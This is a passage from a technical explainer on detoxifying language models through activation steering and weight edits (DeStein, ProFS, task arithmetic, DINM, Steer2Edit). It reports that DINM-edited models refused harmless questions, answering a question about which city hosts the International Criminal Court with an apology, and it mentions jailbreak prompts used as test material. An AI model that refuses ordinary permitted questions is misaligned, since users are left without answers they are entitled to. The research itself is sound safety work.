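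Steering also raised GPT-2 Large's perplexity by 39% on both toxic and non-toxic prompts, which Li and colleagues attribute to treating all prompts the same way. They suggest steering only when a toxicity classifier detects a need. *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025) takes a similar approach, adjusting the strength at each token, and reports a better balance between reducing toxicity and preserving usefulness.

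### Is toxicity a single direction?

A fixed vector can work for every prompt only if the difference between the activations for toxic and clean text is roughly the same across prompts. This assumption applies the linear representation hypothesis, that a model represents high-level concepts as directions in its activation space. Turner and colleagues proposed that such a direction stays approximately the same across a broad class of inputs. Toxification reversal can rely on a weaker assumption because it recomputes the direction at each token.

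Li and colleagues' probes support the hypothesis. Some heads, such as the sixth in layer 23 of GPT-2 Large, separate toxic texts from clean ones well, and a two-dimensional plot of that head's outputs shows two distinct groups. Others, such as the seventh in layer 12, do little better than chance.

The two groups differ in more than toxicity. GPT-2 wrote all the toxic texts and GPT-4 wrote all the clean ones, so a probe could succeed by recognizing GPT-4's style, or the cues from step 4 if they were still attached. Even a perfect probe would show only that the activations contain information that separates the two groups, not that the model uses it when choosing its next word.

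The steering results are better evidence because they show what happens when the activations change. As the steering strength rose from 0.1 to 0.3, 0.4 and 0.6, expected maximum toxicity fell from 0.426 to 0.270, 0.203 and 0.107. This is the effect we would expect from a toxicity direction, at least within this range. Perplexity rose from 27 to 66 over the same range.

*Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, 2026) shows that a longer vector doesn't always mean more of the same concept, and that the sum of two vectors doesn't always mean both concepts together, although the hypothesis is often taken to include both claims. Hewitt used gradient descent to find a single direction that steers a language model towards four different tasks, including writing with negative sentiment, depending only on how strongly it is applied. Hewitt also found two vectors that each steer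 towards their own task but, when added together, steer towards an unrelated third task.

One can object that an optimizer searched for these oddities, whereas DeStein's vectors are plain averages. Hewitt anticipates this objection but sees no reason to call averages more natural, and adds that learned vectors steer better. That reply seems to me to leave part of the objection unanswered.

An experiment designed to find strange directions can prove that they exist, but not that the average difference between toxic and clean texts is one of them. Hewitt accepts that some directions may be truly linear.

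Toxicity fell steadily as DeStein's steering strength increased, but other changes could have gone undetected at some strengths because Li and colleagues measured only toxicity, perplexity and variety across that range. Raising the strength may not simply increase the same effect, and adding a second vector for honesty or brevity may not produce the sum of the two effects, so both need testing. Contrastive activation addition had already given a small hint of this. On Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters, subtracting the flattery vector lowered the flattery score from 0.63 to 0.56, but adding it also lowered the score, to 0.60.

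In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) instead asked whether successful steering puts a model into the state it would naturally be in. They gave models ten worked examples of a task, such as translating English words into Spanish. The answers were correct in some prompts and shuffled among the examples in others. Steering then had to restore the right answer on the shuffled prompts.

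Copying the final token's activation from the correct prompt at one layer and every later layer restored the right answer every time. Copying it at only one layer achieved less than 2% of that effect. A standard steering vector added at that same layer achieved 54% of the effect in a Qwen model and 82% in a Llama model, but it was 77 times as long as the natural difference between the two prompts in Qwen and 26 times as long in Llama. When shrunk to the natural length, the vector did almost nothing, so steering had changed the answer without recreating the model's natural state at that layer.

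The same may hold for DeStein, so a drop in toxicity does not show that the model is in the state a polite prompt would produce. The finding about length probably does not apply to DeStein. Shih and colleagues steered one token at one layer on two word tasks. DeStein steers every head in every layer, and at each head it adds at most 38% of the average natural difference, or 76% by the formula in the first version of the paper. Each push is small, though the pushes can build up over 36 layers. Toxification reversal always subtracts at least the full difference, and it subtracted several times as much at the rerun's settings, which may be why it did so much damage in the rerun.

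Shih and colleagues also ran a control that DeStein lacks, replacing the steering vector with others of the same length. In Llama, only the original vector worked. In Qwen, a vector built for a different task worked at least as well, as did two taken directly from the difference between correct and shuffled prompts, and even a random vector had some effect. Li and colleagues did not try random vectors, so part of DeStein's benefit could come from disturbing the model in almost any direction. The MLP result suggests that this part is not large, since the MLP version disturbed the text far more but removed less toxicity.

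## Removing toxic directions from the weights with ProFS

Unlike DeStein, ProFS (projection filter for subspaces) changes a model's weights once, after which the model runs like any other. In *Model Editing as a Robust and Denoised Variant of DPO*, Uppaal, He and colleagues (2024) needed only 500 pairs of toxic and clean texts for the edit. ProFS reduced toxicity more than DPO, a common form of preference training, on four of five models, and it usually raised perplexity by less than 10%. ProFS and toxification reversal did about equally well in a direct comparison.

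### From pairs of texts to an edited matrix

ProFS edits the second of the two matrices in an MLP block. The first matrix determines how strongly each of the block's inner units responds to the current token. The second holds one fixed vector per unit, and the block adds these vectors to the residual stream in proportion to the responses. Researchers call this matrix the "MLP value" weights, which are separate from the value vectors of attention heads.

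The pairs come from a 2024 study of DPO by Lee and others, who took clean passages from Wikipedia and used PPLM to generate toxic counterparts.

1. The model reads both texts of every pair. At each layer, the method records the activations at the last token, as Uppaal, Dey and colleagues (2025) explain in an online summary with the same title. The toxic texts give the rows of a matrix $X^+$ and the clean texts the rows of $X^-$.
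2. The method subtracts $X^-$ from $X^+$, which leaves one difference per pair.
3. It averages the clean rows to get a vector $\mu$, then removes the component along $\mu$ from every difference.
4. Singular value decomposition finds the direction that accounts for most of what remains, then the next most important direction at right angles to it, and so on. The method keeps the first $k$, which is two for GPT-2 Medium and ten for the larger models.
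5. It removes these $k$ directions from the vector of every inner unit.

In formulas,

$$T = (X^+ - X^-)\left(I - \frac{\mu\mu^\top}{\lVert \mu \rVert^2}\right), \qquad P = \sum_{i=1}^{k} v_i v_i^\top, \qquad W^{\text{new}} = (I - P)\,W$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix, $v_1, \dots, v_k$ are the directions from step 4, each of length 1, and the columns of $W$ are the units' vectors. Multiplying by $P$ gives the part of a vector that lies along the toxic directions, so multiplying by $I - P$ gives the rest.

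Suppose the residual stream has only two numbers and a single pair of texts has activations (5.2, 3.6) for the toxic text and (3, 4) for the clean one.

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Difference | (5.2, 3.6) − (3, 4) | (2.2, −0.4) |
| Direction of the mean | (3, 4) / 5 | (0.6, 0.8) |
| Length of the difference along it | 2.2 × 0.6 − 0.4 × 0.8 | 1 |
| Difference without that component | (2.2, −0.4) − 1 × (0.6, 0.8) | (1.6, −1.2) |
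| Toxic direction, at length 1 | (1.6, −1.2) / 2 | (0.8, −0.6) |

The edit now removes (0.8, −0.6) from the vectors of four inner units.

| Unit's vector | Part along the toxic direction | Edited vector |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.8 × (0.8, −0.6) = (0.64, −0.48) | (0.36, 0.48) |
| (0.8, −0.6) | all of it | (0, 0) |
| (−0.8, 0.6) | all of it | (0, 0) |
| (0.6, 0.8) | none | (0.6, 0.8) |

When vectors have two numbers, removing the mean's direction leaves only one direction. Vectors in GPT-2 Medium's residual stream have 1,024 numbers, so removing two directions leaves most of each vector unchanged.

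The third unit pushed the stream *away* from the toxic direction, and the edit removed that push too. A projection only stops the edited blocks from moving the stream either way along that axis. It does not move the model towards clean text, as steering does. Attention heads and unedited layers can still add toxic components.

### Why the edit spares common words

To find out what a direction represents, Uppaal and colleagues applied the logit lens to it and listed the highest-scoring words. These are the results for layer 14 of GPT-2 Medium.

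| Direction | Highest-scoring words |
|---|---|
| Mean of the clean texts | comma, full stop, "and", "the", "in" |
| First singular vector | obscenities and sexist insults |
| Second singular vector | "damn", "really", "kinda", "stupid", swear words |
| Third singular vector | "disclaimer", "Opinion", "Statement", "Brief" |
| Fourth singular vector | "nation", "globalization", "continent", "empire" |

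The mean mostly represents punctuation and function words. Toxic and clean texts contain different amounts of this component, so some of it survives the subtraction in step 2. Without step 3, the first direction removed would be almost exactly the mean, and the model would lose much of its ability to write ordinary sentences. When Uppaal and colleagues skipped step 3, the model continued "The quick brown fox" with "urchin". Toxicity was 9.9%, compared with 26.8% when they included the step, but perplexity was 95, compared with 32.5.

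The number of directions removed matters for a similar reason. At layer 14, the third and fourth directions represent topics, so removing them could damage harmless text. At layer 16, however, the third direction also consists of sexual and violent terms, and the edit does not remove it when $k = 2$. Even the second direction is partly informal language. Uppaal and colleagues acknowledge that methods of this kind are very sensitive to the choice of directions.

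The choice of layers matters even more. Editing layers 15 to 24 of GPT-2 Medium reduced toxicity from 48% to 27%, but editing layers 1 to 10 raised it to 75%. (The paper's main text gives layer 11 as the start of the edit, but the published result matches the appendix, which gives layers 15 to 24.) The upper layers were also the important ones for toxification reversal.

### Results against preference training

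Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model on pairs of texts, one preferred and one rejected. This training raises the probability of the preferred text relative to the rejected one. Uppaal and colleagues used 2,000 pairs for DPO and 500 for ProFS.

They prompted each model with the hardest prompts in RealToxicityPrompts and scored the continuations with Detoxify, an open-source classifier. Perplexity is each model's own perplexity on Wikipedia text, and ability is its average accuracy on seven tests of reading, reasoning and knowledge. Each cell lists the results for the plain model, DPO and ProFS, in that order.

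| Model | Toxicity (%) | Perplexity | Ability (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 48.0, 36.4, 26.8 | 29.7, 29.9, 32.5 | not tested |
| Mistral 7B | 42.5, 36.4, 30.4 | 7.5, 7.5, 8.0 | 64.2, 65.3, 63.6 |
| Mistral 7B, instruction-tuned | 33.5, 24.0, 26.0 | 8.2, 8.4, 8.8 | 63.6, 63.7, 63.2 |
| OPT 6.7B | 46.5, 45.3, 43.5 | 14.7, 14.4, 13.8 | 51.6, 51.6, 51.8 |
| GPT-J 6B | 45.3, 43.7, 37.4 | 13.2, 14.0, 14.5 | 51.9, 52.5, 52.5 |

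ProFS reduced general ability only slightly, but its effect on toxicity varied widely between models. It cut toxicity by 44% on GPT-2 Medium but by only 6% on OPT, where DeStein was also less effective. DPO did better than ProFS on the instruction-tuned Mistral.

The comparison probably understates what DPO can do. Uppaal and colleagues tuned the number of directions for ProFS by cross-validation but ran DPO with default settings, and DPO barely changed anything on OPT and GPT-J. Still, ProFS needs less data. With 50 pairs, it reduced GPT-2 Medium's toxicity to 30.6%, lower than with DPO on 2,000 pairs. With five pairs, toxicity was 40.7%, though that result varied by about four points between runs. On one graphics card with 500 pairs, ProFS took 16 seconds and DPO took 187.

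A few sample answers suggest that the edited Mistral model can still discuss offensive language. It explained the origin of a swear word and why slurs hurt people, and it used the words themselves.

Uppaal and colleagues also tried the method on a broader dataset about helpful and harmless answers. GPT-4o mini preferred the edited Mistral's answers to the plain model's 78% of the time, compared with 74% for DPO. But these judgments can be too lenient. In one winning answer, the edited model told a user who wanted to build a phishing site that doing so was impossible, then added that the user could try and would "probably succeed".

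### Why swapped labels do no harm

People often disagree about which text is toxic, so training data contains labeling mistakes. To imitate these mistakes, Uppaal and colleagues swapped the toxic and clean labels in some of the 500 pairs for GPT-2 Medium. With half of the pairs swapped, the model's toxicity with DPO rose from 37.6% to 51.4%, higher than the plain model's. With ProFS, it rose only from 26.8% to 28.2%.

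The explanation is simple. Swapping a pair turns its difference $t_i$ into $-t_i$, and the singular vectors depend only on

$$T^\top T = \sum_i t_i t_i^\top$$

where the two minus signs cancel. The small change in the results probably comes from the mean, which the method computes from the texts *labelled* clean.

The drawback of this robustness is that ProFS doesn't use the information about which text is toxic. If someone swapped every label to try to make a model ruder, the edit would be nearly the same. The proof also doesn't cover every kind of labelling error. A pair in which neither text is toxic still adds noise, and the dataset contains such pairs. For example, one text labelled toxic is a harmless passage about a netball tournament.

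### The comparison with a single step of DPO

Uppaal and colleagues describe ProFS as a denoised version of one DPO training step. They model a text's activation as the sum of a common-word part, a topic part, random noise and, if the text is toxic, a toxic part. Subtracting the activations of the two texts in a pair cancels the topic part they share, and step 3 removes the common-word part. Singular value decomposition then keeps the directions that many pairs share and discards most of the noise.

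In a simplified model with one weight matrix, the first step of DPO also depends on the difference between toxic and clean activations, but each activation is multiplied by a vector for the word that follows it. Common words, topics and noise therefore remain in the result, and only averaging over many pairs reduces the noise. That would explain why DPO needs more data.

Uppaal and colleagues measured how much of DPO's first update lies in the toxic directions that ProFS finds. The overlap was much larger than for a random matrix, and it grew in later layers and with more pairs. But the part inside these directions was less than half as long as the whole update, so most of the update lies elsewhere. The rest may include both noise and useful changes that ProFS doesn't make.

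The simplified model also doesn't quite match the edit, because its formula has the toxic directions on the input side of the matrix, whereas ProFS removes them from the output side. The link with DPO is therefore a helpful analogy rather than a derivation of the method.

Full DPO training changes a model in a more complicated way than ProFS does. Yang, Sondej and colleagues found in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* that dampening toxic units accounts for only 2.5% to 24% of DPO's effect across four models. The rest comes from small shifts across all the MLP units, including some that promote the opposite of toxicity, which a projection cannot do.

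### Editing weights or steering activations

Uppaal and colleagues object to steering during generation because, unlike a weight edit, it often needs extra operations and changes to the model's architecture. The objection is strong against toxification reversal, which processes three sequences for every token. It is weaker against DeStein, which added 14% to the running time, and against fixed steering vectors that can be built into the weights.

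The methods also act on different parts of the model. Toxification reversal corrects the outputs of attention heads, while ProFS edits MLP weights because earlier studies had found that these weights store recognizable concepts. Steering the MLP blocks had worked badly in earlier tests, perhaps because the steering strengths were poorly chosen. ProFS uses a projection, which has no strength to set, and its results show that MLP blocks can be a good target. Uppaal and colleagues left attention heads to future work.

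They did run the two methods side by side, on GPT-2 Medium. Perplexity here is that of the generated text under GPT-2 XL.

| Method | Toxicity (%) | Perplexity | Toxicity (%) after swapping |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 48.0 | 18.5 | |
| DPO | 36.3 | 19.0 | 51.4 |
| Toxification reversal | 27.9 | 18.7 | 54.9 |
| ProFS | 26.8 | 19.0 | 28.2 |
| DExperts | 13.9 | 26.4 | 88.0 |

ProFS and toxification reversal differ by one point, which is about as much as ProFS varies between runs, so the two are effectively tied. Toxification reversal also needs no example texts. The paper doesn't list the exponents for toxification reversal, but perplexity rose by only 1%, so this run evidently avoided the damage seen in Li and colleagues' rerun.

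The last column is less informative than it looks because the researchers tested the methods differently. For ProFS and DPO, they swapped the labels of half the pairs. For toxification reversal, they exchanged the positive and negative prefixes, which steers the text towards toxicity. Labelling errors would not cause this exchange, since the method has no labels.

Two later papers, *GloSS over Toxicity* (2025) and *Projecting Out the Malice* by Duan, Yin and colleagues, propose a single set of toxic directions for the whole model instead of a separate set for each layer. One reason to do this is that ProFS removes the directions it finds at layer 18, for example, only from layer 18, so layer 19 may still write along those directions.

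### Task arithmetic

Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, took a less direct route. They first trained a copy of the model on toxic comments, then subtracted the change from the original weights:

$$\tau = \theta_{\text{toxic}} - \theta, \qquad \theta^{\text{new}} = \theta - \lambda\,\tau$$

If training moves a weight from 0.50 to 0.58 and $\lambda$ is 0.5, the edited weight is 0.46. Unlike ProFS, this method changes weights throughout the model and needs a full round of training.

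On GPT-2 Large, the share of toxic texts fell from 4.8% to 0.8%, while perplexity on Wikipedia text rose only from 16.4 to 16.9. Training on clean comments instead gave 1.8% toxic texts and a perplexity of 17.2. Subtracting a random vector of the same size changed nothing, so the benefit did not come from merely disturbing the weights. The effect was smaller on smaller models. On the smallest GPT-2, the share of toxic texts fell from 3.7% to 2.5%. The toxicity figures come from 1,000 texts that all began "I don't care if this is controversial". Ilharco and colleagues also reduced toxicity on RealToxicityPrompts, but they saw much room for improvement on its hardest prompts.

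Newer models have proved more difficult. In *UniDetox*, Lu, Isonuma and colleagues (2025) compared task arithmetic with their own method, which trains a model on a small set of synthetic texts. They generate these texts with GPT-2 XL, favouring words that have a higher probability under the ordinary model than under a copy trained on hate speech. Training on the same texts can also detoxify other models.

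The prompts below are about people with disabilities, whom the hate speech data did not cover. Each cell gives the toxicity probability, followed by the generated text's perplexity under Llama-2-7B.

| Model | Plain | Task arithmetic | UniDetox |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-6.7B | 82%, 17.3 | 56%, 25.9 | 17%, 10.6 |
| Falcon-7B | 53%, 10.7 | 47%, 32.7 | 27%, 7.9 |
| Llama-2-7B | 49%, 8.6 | 47%, 9.4 | 26%, 7.7 |

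On GPT-2 XL, task arithmetic reduced toxicity probability from 41% to 38%, and UniDetox reduced it to 25%. UniDetox's low perplexity doesn't necessarily mean better writing, because variety also fell, with distinct-2 dropping from 0.41 to 0.27 on OPT. MMLU accuracy on Llama-2-7B also dropped, from 41.7% to 36.3%.

Task arithmetic is very sensitive to $\lambda$. With $\lambda = 0.14$, perplexity was 26 on OPT, 73 on Llama-2-7B and 276 on Falcon. Lu and colleagues chose $\lambda$ separately for each model under a limit on perplexity. The limit for Llama-2-7B was tight, which left little room to reduce toxicity. The published result for OPT appears to exceed its limit. This helps explain why the method looks so much better on OPT.

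*Decomposing Task Vectors for Refined Model Editing* (2025) offers another explanation for the failure on Llama-2-7B. The change made by toxic training includes components that other kinds of training share, so subtracting it also harms unrelated abilities. The paper reports better results from removing the shared components before subtracting, much as ProFS removes the mean.

### DINM

In *Detoxifying Large Language Models via Knowledge Editing*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) edited a model using a single example, which consisted of a harmful question inside a jailbreak prompt, a safe answer and an unsafe answer. Their method, DINM, finds the layer where the activations for the two answers differ most. It then trains only that layer's MLP value weights to make the safe answer more likely, with a penalty for changing the response to an ordinary request.

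The test measured how often models answered harmful questions safely, not how rude their text was. On questions and attacks that differed from the example, the average share of safe answers rose from 44% to 87% for Llama-2-7B-chat and from 47% to 97% for Mistral 7B. In a separate test, DINM scored 92% to DPO's 84% on Llama, and 97% to 94% on Mistral.

Besides editing the weights, DINM adds an instruction to the end of every user's question, asking for a correct answer if the request is reasonable. That instruction alone produced about half of the improvement on both models.

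The edited models also tended to produce repetitive text and refuse harmless questions. When asked which city hosts the International Criminal Court, they usually responded with an apology and a statement that they had no opinions. Mistral's accuracy on trivia questions fell from 51% to 48%, and its summaries got worse. In the separate test on Mistral, trivia accuracy fell to 6% with DPO, compared with 43% with DINM.

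## Which steering methods can be turned into weight edits

Some steering methods can be turned into weight edits that give exactly the same output. A fixed vector like DeStein's can be built into the weights if it is added at every token, and so can a projection like the one in ProFS. Toxification reversal has no exact equivalent in the weights, because its correction depends on two other runs of the model.

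### A fixed vector becomes a bias

An attention block multiplies a head's output $v$ by the matrix $W_O$ and then, in many models, adds a constant vector $b$, called the bias. If steering adds a fixed vector $z$ to $v$, the result is

$$(v + z)\,W_O + b = v\,W_O + (b + z\,W_O)$$

The right-hand side describes an unsteered head with a new bias, $b + zW_O$. With several heads, each head adds its own term to the bias.

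Suppose $b$ is zero and

$$z = (-1,\ 1), \qquad W_O = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad z\,W_O = (-1,\ -1)$$

| Head's output | Block's output without steering | With steering | With the new bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | (2, 5) | (1, 2) times $W_O$ = (1, 4) | (2, 5) + (−1, −1) = (1, 4) |
| (0, 3) | (0, 3) | (−1, 4) times $W_O$ = (−1, 2) | (0, 3) + (−1, −1) = (−1, 2) |

GPT-2 Large already has a bias of 1,280 numbers in each attention block, as many as DeStein stores for that layer's 20 heads. Adding DeStein's vectors to this bias would remove the 14% of extra running time that Li and colleagues measured. Llama models have no such bias, so the edit would require adding one.

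A bias acts at every token, including those of the prompt. DeStein's formula doesn't depend on a token's position, but an implementation could still steer only the newest token at each step. A bias would then not be equivalent, because it would also change the activations of the earlier prompt tokens, which later tokens draw on through attention. Anyone converting DeStein should therefore first check that both versions give the same outputs. Contrastive activation addition steers only the tokens after the user's prompt, and activation addition steers only those at the start of the prompt, so neither is exactly equivalent to a bias.

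Toxification reversal restores each activation's original length after steering. This step would also keep steering from being equivalent to a bias edit, even with a fixed vector, because the rescaling factor varies between activations while a bias is constant. DeStein does not rescale activations in this way.

### A projection becomes a new matrix

Projecting out a direction $d$ of length 1 means subtracting whatever part of an activation lies along $d$. If a matrix $W$ produces the activation from an input $a$, then

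$$(I - dd^\top)(W a) = \big[(I - dd^\top)\,W\big]\,a$$

The left side corrects the activation at every token. The right side changes the matrix once. For example, with $d = (0.6,\ 0.8)$,

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 3 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad I - dd^\top = \begin{pmatrix} 0.64 & -0.48 \\ -0.48 & 0.36 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W^{\text{new}} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.8 & -0.8 \\ -0.6 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix}$$

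For the input (2, 1), the original matrix gives (5, 5). The part of this output along $d$ is (4.2, 5.6). Subtracting it leaves (0.8, −0.6), which the new matrix gives directly.

If the block adds a bias, the bias needs the same projection. ProFS changes only $W$, so it is equivalent to projecting the MLP's output before the block adds its bias.

Projecting $d$ out of the residual stream itself is harder to turn into a weight edit. By layer 20, the stream is a sum of what all the earlier layers wrote, so no single matrix produces it. Removing $d$ would mean editing every earlier matrix and bias that writes to the stream, including the token embeddings, which would also change the earlier layers' behaviour. A fixed vector avoids this problem because adding it to the stream is the same as adding it to the preceding block's bias.

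### A recomputed difference fits no fixed edit

Toxification reversal subtracts $\Delta v$, the difference between a head's outputs under the two prefixes. This difference can vary between two prompts even if the head's plain output is the same at the end of both, say (1, 1), because the prefixes can affect each prompt differently.

| Prompt | Plain output | $\Delta v$ | Output after steering |
|---|---|---|---|
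| About a neighbour | (1, 1) | (0.4, 0) | (0.6, 1) |
| About refugees | (1, 1) | (0, 0.4) | (1, 0.6) |

A fixed matrix and bias placed after this head would receive (1, 1) in both cases, so they would give the same result. Only the prefixed runs contain the information that distinguishes the two cases, and an edited model does not perform those runs.

Small differences between plain outputs don't solve the problem, though two outputs will rarely be identical. A matrix and bias that act on a head's 64 numbers can generally match arbitrary corrections at up to 65 tokens. Even $W_O$, which acts on all 20 heads of GPT-2 Large together, can match arbitrary corrections at only 1,281 tokens.

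The best single vector for the two prompts is the average of the two differences, (0.2, 0.2). Subtracting it gives (0.8, 0.8) for both prompts, so every number is off by 0.2. A fixed vector like this can be built into a bias, but the method is then offline steering.

### Converting a prompt into weights

Mazzawi, Dherin and colleagues (2025), in *Transmuting prompts into weights*, worked on the same problem for instructions in general. They started from an earlier proof that changing one block's MLP weights can exactly reproduce the effect of an instruction, but that each token needs a different change. Let $a$ be the attention output without the instruction and $\delta$ the difference that the instruction makes. The required change is

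$$\Delta W = \frac{W\delta\,a^\top}{\lVert a \rVert^2}$$

Multiplying this weight change by $a$ gives $W\delta$, so the edited matrix turns $a$ into $W(a + \delta)$, the output the original matrix would give with the instruction present. A second change, to the bias, adds $\delta$ to the residual stream. At a token with a different $a$ and $\delta$, the same edit gives the wrong result.

Mazzawi and colleagues therefore looked for the one fixed edit that minimizes total squared error over a set of examples. The best bias edit is the plain average of the differences, which helps justify the averaging in DeStein and contrastive activation addition. The best matrix edit is a least-squares fit. They applied both edits layer by layer to Gemma 3, an instruction-tuned Google model with 1 billion parameters, and tested the edited model without the instruction.

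| Task | Original model with the instruction | Edited model without it |
|---|---|---|
| Adding or multiplying numbers | 100% | 100% |
| French to English | 97.4% | 92.7% |
| Naming a country's capital | 79.0% | 47.6% |
| Recalling 32 invented word pairs | 100% | 91% |

Ten examples were enough for the arithmetic. But recall of the invented pairs got much worse when the questions were formatted differently from the examples, so the edit had partly fitted the examples' wording.

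They also converted an instruction to rewrite toxic comments politely into a weight edit. Toxicity fell from 90.5% in the original comments to 6.2% in the edited model's versions, about the same as with the instruction (6.7%). The edited model's versions were less similar in meaning to human rewrites, scoring 62.2 compared with 68.1 with the instruction. This test is weak evidence about free generation, because a model can paraphrase politely on request and still continue an ordinary prompt with abuse.

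### Corrections that depend on the activation

A correction can vary with the activation and still fit into the weights, as long as it is a matrix times the activation plus a constant. Zhu and Khalili (2026), in *WAQS*, get such corrections from a quadratic probe, a classifier that scores an activation $x$ for some concept:

$$f(x) = x^\top W_p\,x + w_p^\top x + b_p$$

Steering moves $x$ in the direction in which the score rises fastest:

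$$x^{\text{new}} = x + \alpha\,(2W_p\,x + w_p) = (I + 2\alpha W_p)\,x + \alpha\,w_p$$

The layer that produces $x$ can absorb both parts. Suppose the activation is a single number, the score is $-(x-1)^2$ and $\alpha$ is 0.25. Then $x^{\text{new}} = 0.5x + 0.5$, which moves 3 to 2, moves −1 to 0 and leaves 1 where it is. A fixed vector would move all three by the same amount. Halving the weights and bias that produce $x$, then adding 0.5 to the bias, builds this correction into the model.

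Zhu and Khalili prove that steering along the gradient of a smooth score reduces to multiplying by a matrix and adding a constant only if the score is at most quadratic. Both earlier cases fit the formula. The correction is a fixed vector when $W_p = 0$, and a projection when the score is $(d^\top x)^2$ and $\alpha = -\tfrac{1}{2}$.

Their main experiment steered one attention head of Llama-2-7B on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. GPT-4o judged 41.6% of the answers truthful when the steering direction adapted to the activation, compared with 39.5% when the direction was the average difference between true and false examples. Freezing the adaptive direction at its average over the training set lowered the figure to 38.6%, so the benefit came from the adaptation. The benefit was small, and the model also predicted ordinary text slightly worse with adaptive steering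 than with the average difference.

Zhu and Khalili did not test toxicity. Toxification reversal corrects the neighbour and refugee prompts above differently, but their method can't, because it would apply the same correction to two identical head outputs.

### GPT-6 Astra's edit

A weight edit by an AI model attracted wide attention in November 2026. In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to make a small model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, better at mathematics without using gradients. Astra changed 0.016% of the weights, and accuracy on the MATH-500 benchmark rose from 7.9% to 48.1%. Before the edit, the small model had usually failed by repeating itself until it ran out of tokens. Takehi and colleagues presented the result as evidence that language models can read and write weights directly.

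Two weeks later, *A closer look at “Sparks of Weight-Space Programming”* (Wang, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) showed that the edit is equivalent to context-dependent activation steering. The edit pushes the activations along one fixed direction, with a strength that depends linearly on the current activations.

The algebra is close to that of ProFS. As Barry (2026), in *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?*, explains, Astra wrote four pairs of short texts, each with a repetitive and a productive version, and took the average difference in the residual stream as a direction $u$. It then changed the vectors $w_j$ of the MLP's inner units:

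$$w_j^{\text{new}} = w_j - \alpha\,(u^\top w_j)\,u$$

At $\alpha = 1$ this is a projection. Astra's final edit used $\alpha = 6$ for 64 units in each of two layers, which turns a component of +1 along $u$ into −5. In Astra's trials on practice problems, the original model got about 9% right. Projecting $u$ out of every unit in the two layers raised this to 33%, and the final edit raised it to 55%. A random direction gave 12.5%, so the choice of direction mattered.

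ProFS could use the same formula with $\alpha$ above 1 to push the model away from toxic text instead of only removing the toxic directions. But that would also reverse the units that already push away from toxicity, so selecting the right units would be important.

### Editing some components more than others

In *Steer2Edit*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) use a steering vector to choose which parts of a model to edit and by how much, rather than trying to reproduce the steering itself. For each attention head and MLP unit, they calculate the cosine $g$ between the steering vector and the component's average output. If $g$ is close to zero, they leave the component unchanged. Otherwise, the edit strength $\lambda$ grows with the distance between $g$ and a threshold. With one possible setting, a cosine of 0.6 gives a strength of 0.5, a cosine of −0.4 gives −0.25, and a cosine of 0.1 gives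 no edit.

Their formula simplifies to

$$W^{\text{new}} = (I + c\,\hat v\hat v^\top)\,W, \qquad c = \frac{\lambda}{\lVert W^\top \hat v \rVert}$$

where $\hat v$ is the steering vector scaled to length 1. The edit makes the component's output along $\hat v$ larger or smaller and leaves the rest alone. At $c = -1$ it is again a projection.

The main experiments tested jailbreak resistance, truthfulness and reasoning length. At equal performance on unrelated tasks, Steer2Edit beat the best of three steering methods by 17.2%, 9.8% and 12.2% respectively. Two of those methods steered only one layer, so part of the advantage may come from Steer2Edit's ability to edit the whole network. The edits for safety and truthfulness were mostly in a few attention heads, whereas shortening the reasoning required changes to many MLP units. Sun and colleagues did not test toxicity, so it is unclear which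 pattern edits to reduce it would follow.

Contrasting examples can also define a direction in a model's weights. *Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic* describes fine-tuning one copy of a model towards a behaviour and another towards its opposite, then adding or subtracting the difference between the two weight changes. Task arithmetic fine-tunes only one copy, towards toxicity.

### Fine-tuning as an activation shift

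Ordinary fine-tuning changes many weights at once, and the match with steering is then only approximate. Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, analysed the MLP block used in most recent models,

$$\text{GLU}(h) = W_d\big(\phi(W_g h) \odot W_u h\big)$$

where $\phi$ is a nonlinear function and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. Steering the input by $\Delta h$ changes $W_g h$ by about as much as a weight change $\Delta W_g$ does if $W_g\,\Delta h = (\Delta W_g)\,h$, and the same goes for $W_u$. Fine-tuning also changes $W_d$, which adds a term that steering the input does not supply. Steering the block's output can make up for it.

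This is a first-order equivalence, so it ignores terms that grow with the square of the change. The corrections in toxification reversal may be too large for the approximation to hold.

Steering and fine-tuning also have different limits. A layer's output is roughly $x + F(x)$, where $x$ is the incoming stream and $F(x)$ is what the MLP adds. Suppose $x$ and $F(x)$ point the same way and the ideal output is $2x + 3F(x)$. Editing the MLP's last matrix can produce $x + 3F(x)$ but leaves $x$ unchanged. Multiplying the sum by a steering matrix can produce $2x + 2F(x)$ or $3x + 3F(x)$. Producing the ideal output requires both an edit that makes the output $x + 1.5F(x)$ and steering that doubles it.

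Adila and colleagues trained the steering with gradients, as one would train weights. Steering each layer's full output came within 0.2% to 0.9% of the accuracy of full fine-tuning on average, while training only 0.04% as many parameters. Training steering and weight changes together did up to 3.8% better than training either alone. These results may not carry over to steering vectors computed from contrasting texts without training.

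Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, describe both fine-tuning and steering as "dynamic weight updates" induced by a control signal. This description can include online steering because the update may change from one token to the next, but it does not produce an edited model that can be saved. They also found that, with every method, stronger control made the output less coherent or less useful for the task.

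### Activation edits and DPO compared on toxicity

The most direct evidence on toxicity comes from Yang and colleagues, who tried to reproduce the effect of DPO without changing any weights. They trained a probe to recognize toxic comments, then sorted the MLP units into four groups by whether their vectors point towards or away from the probe's toxic direction and whether their activations are positive or negative. They took the 55% of units in each group that aligned best with the probe and changed each unit's activation by 1% in the direction that reduces toxicity.

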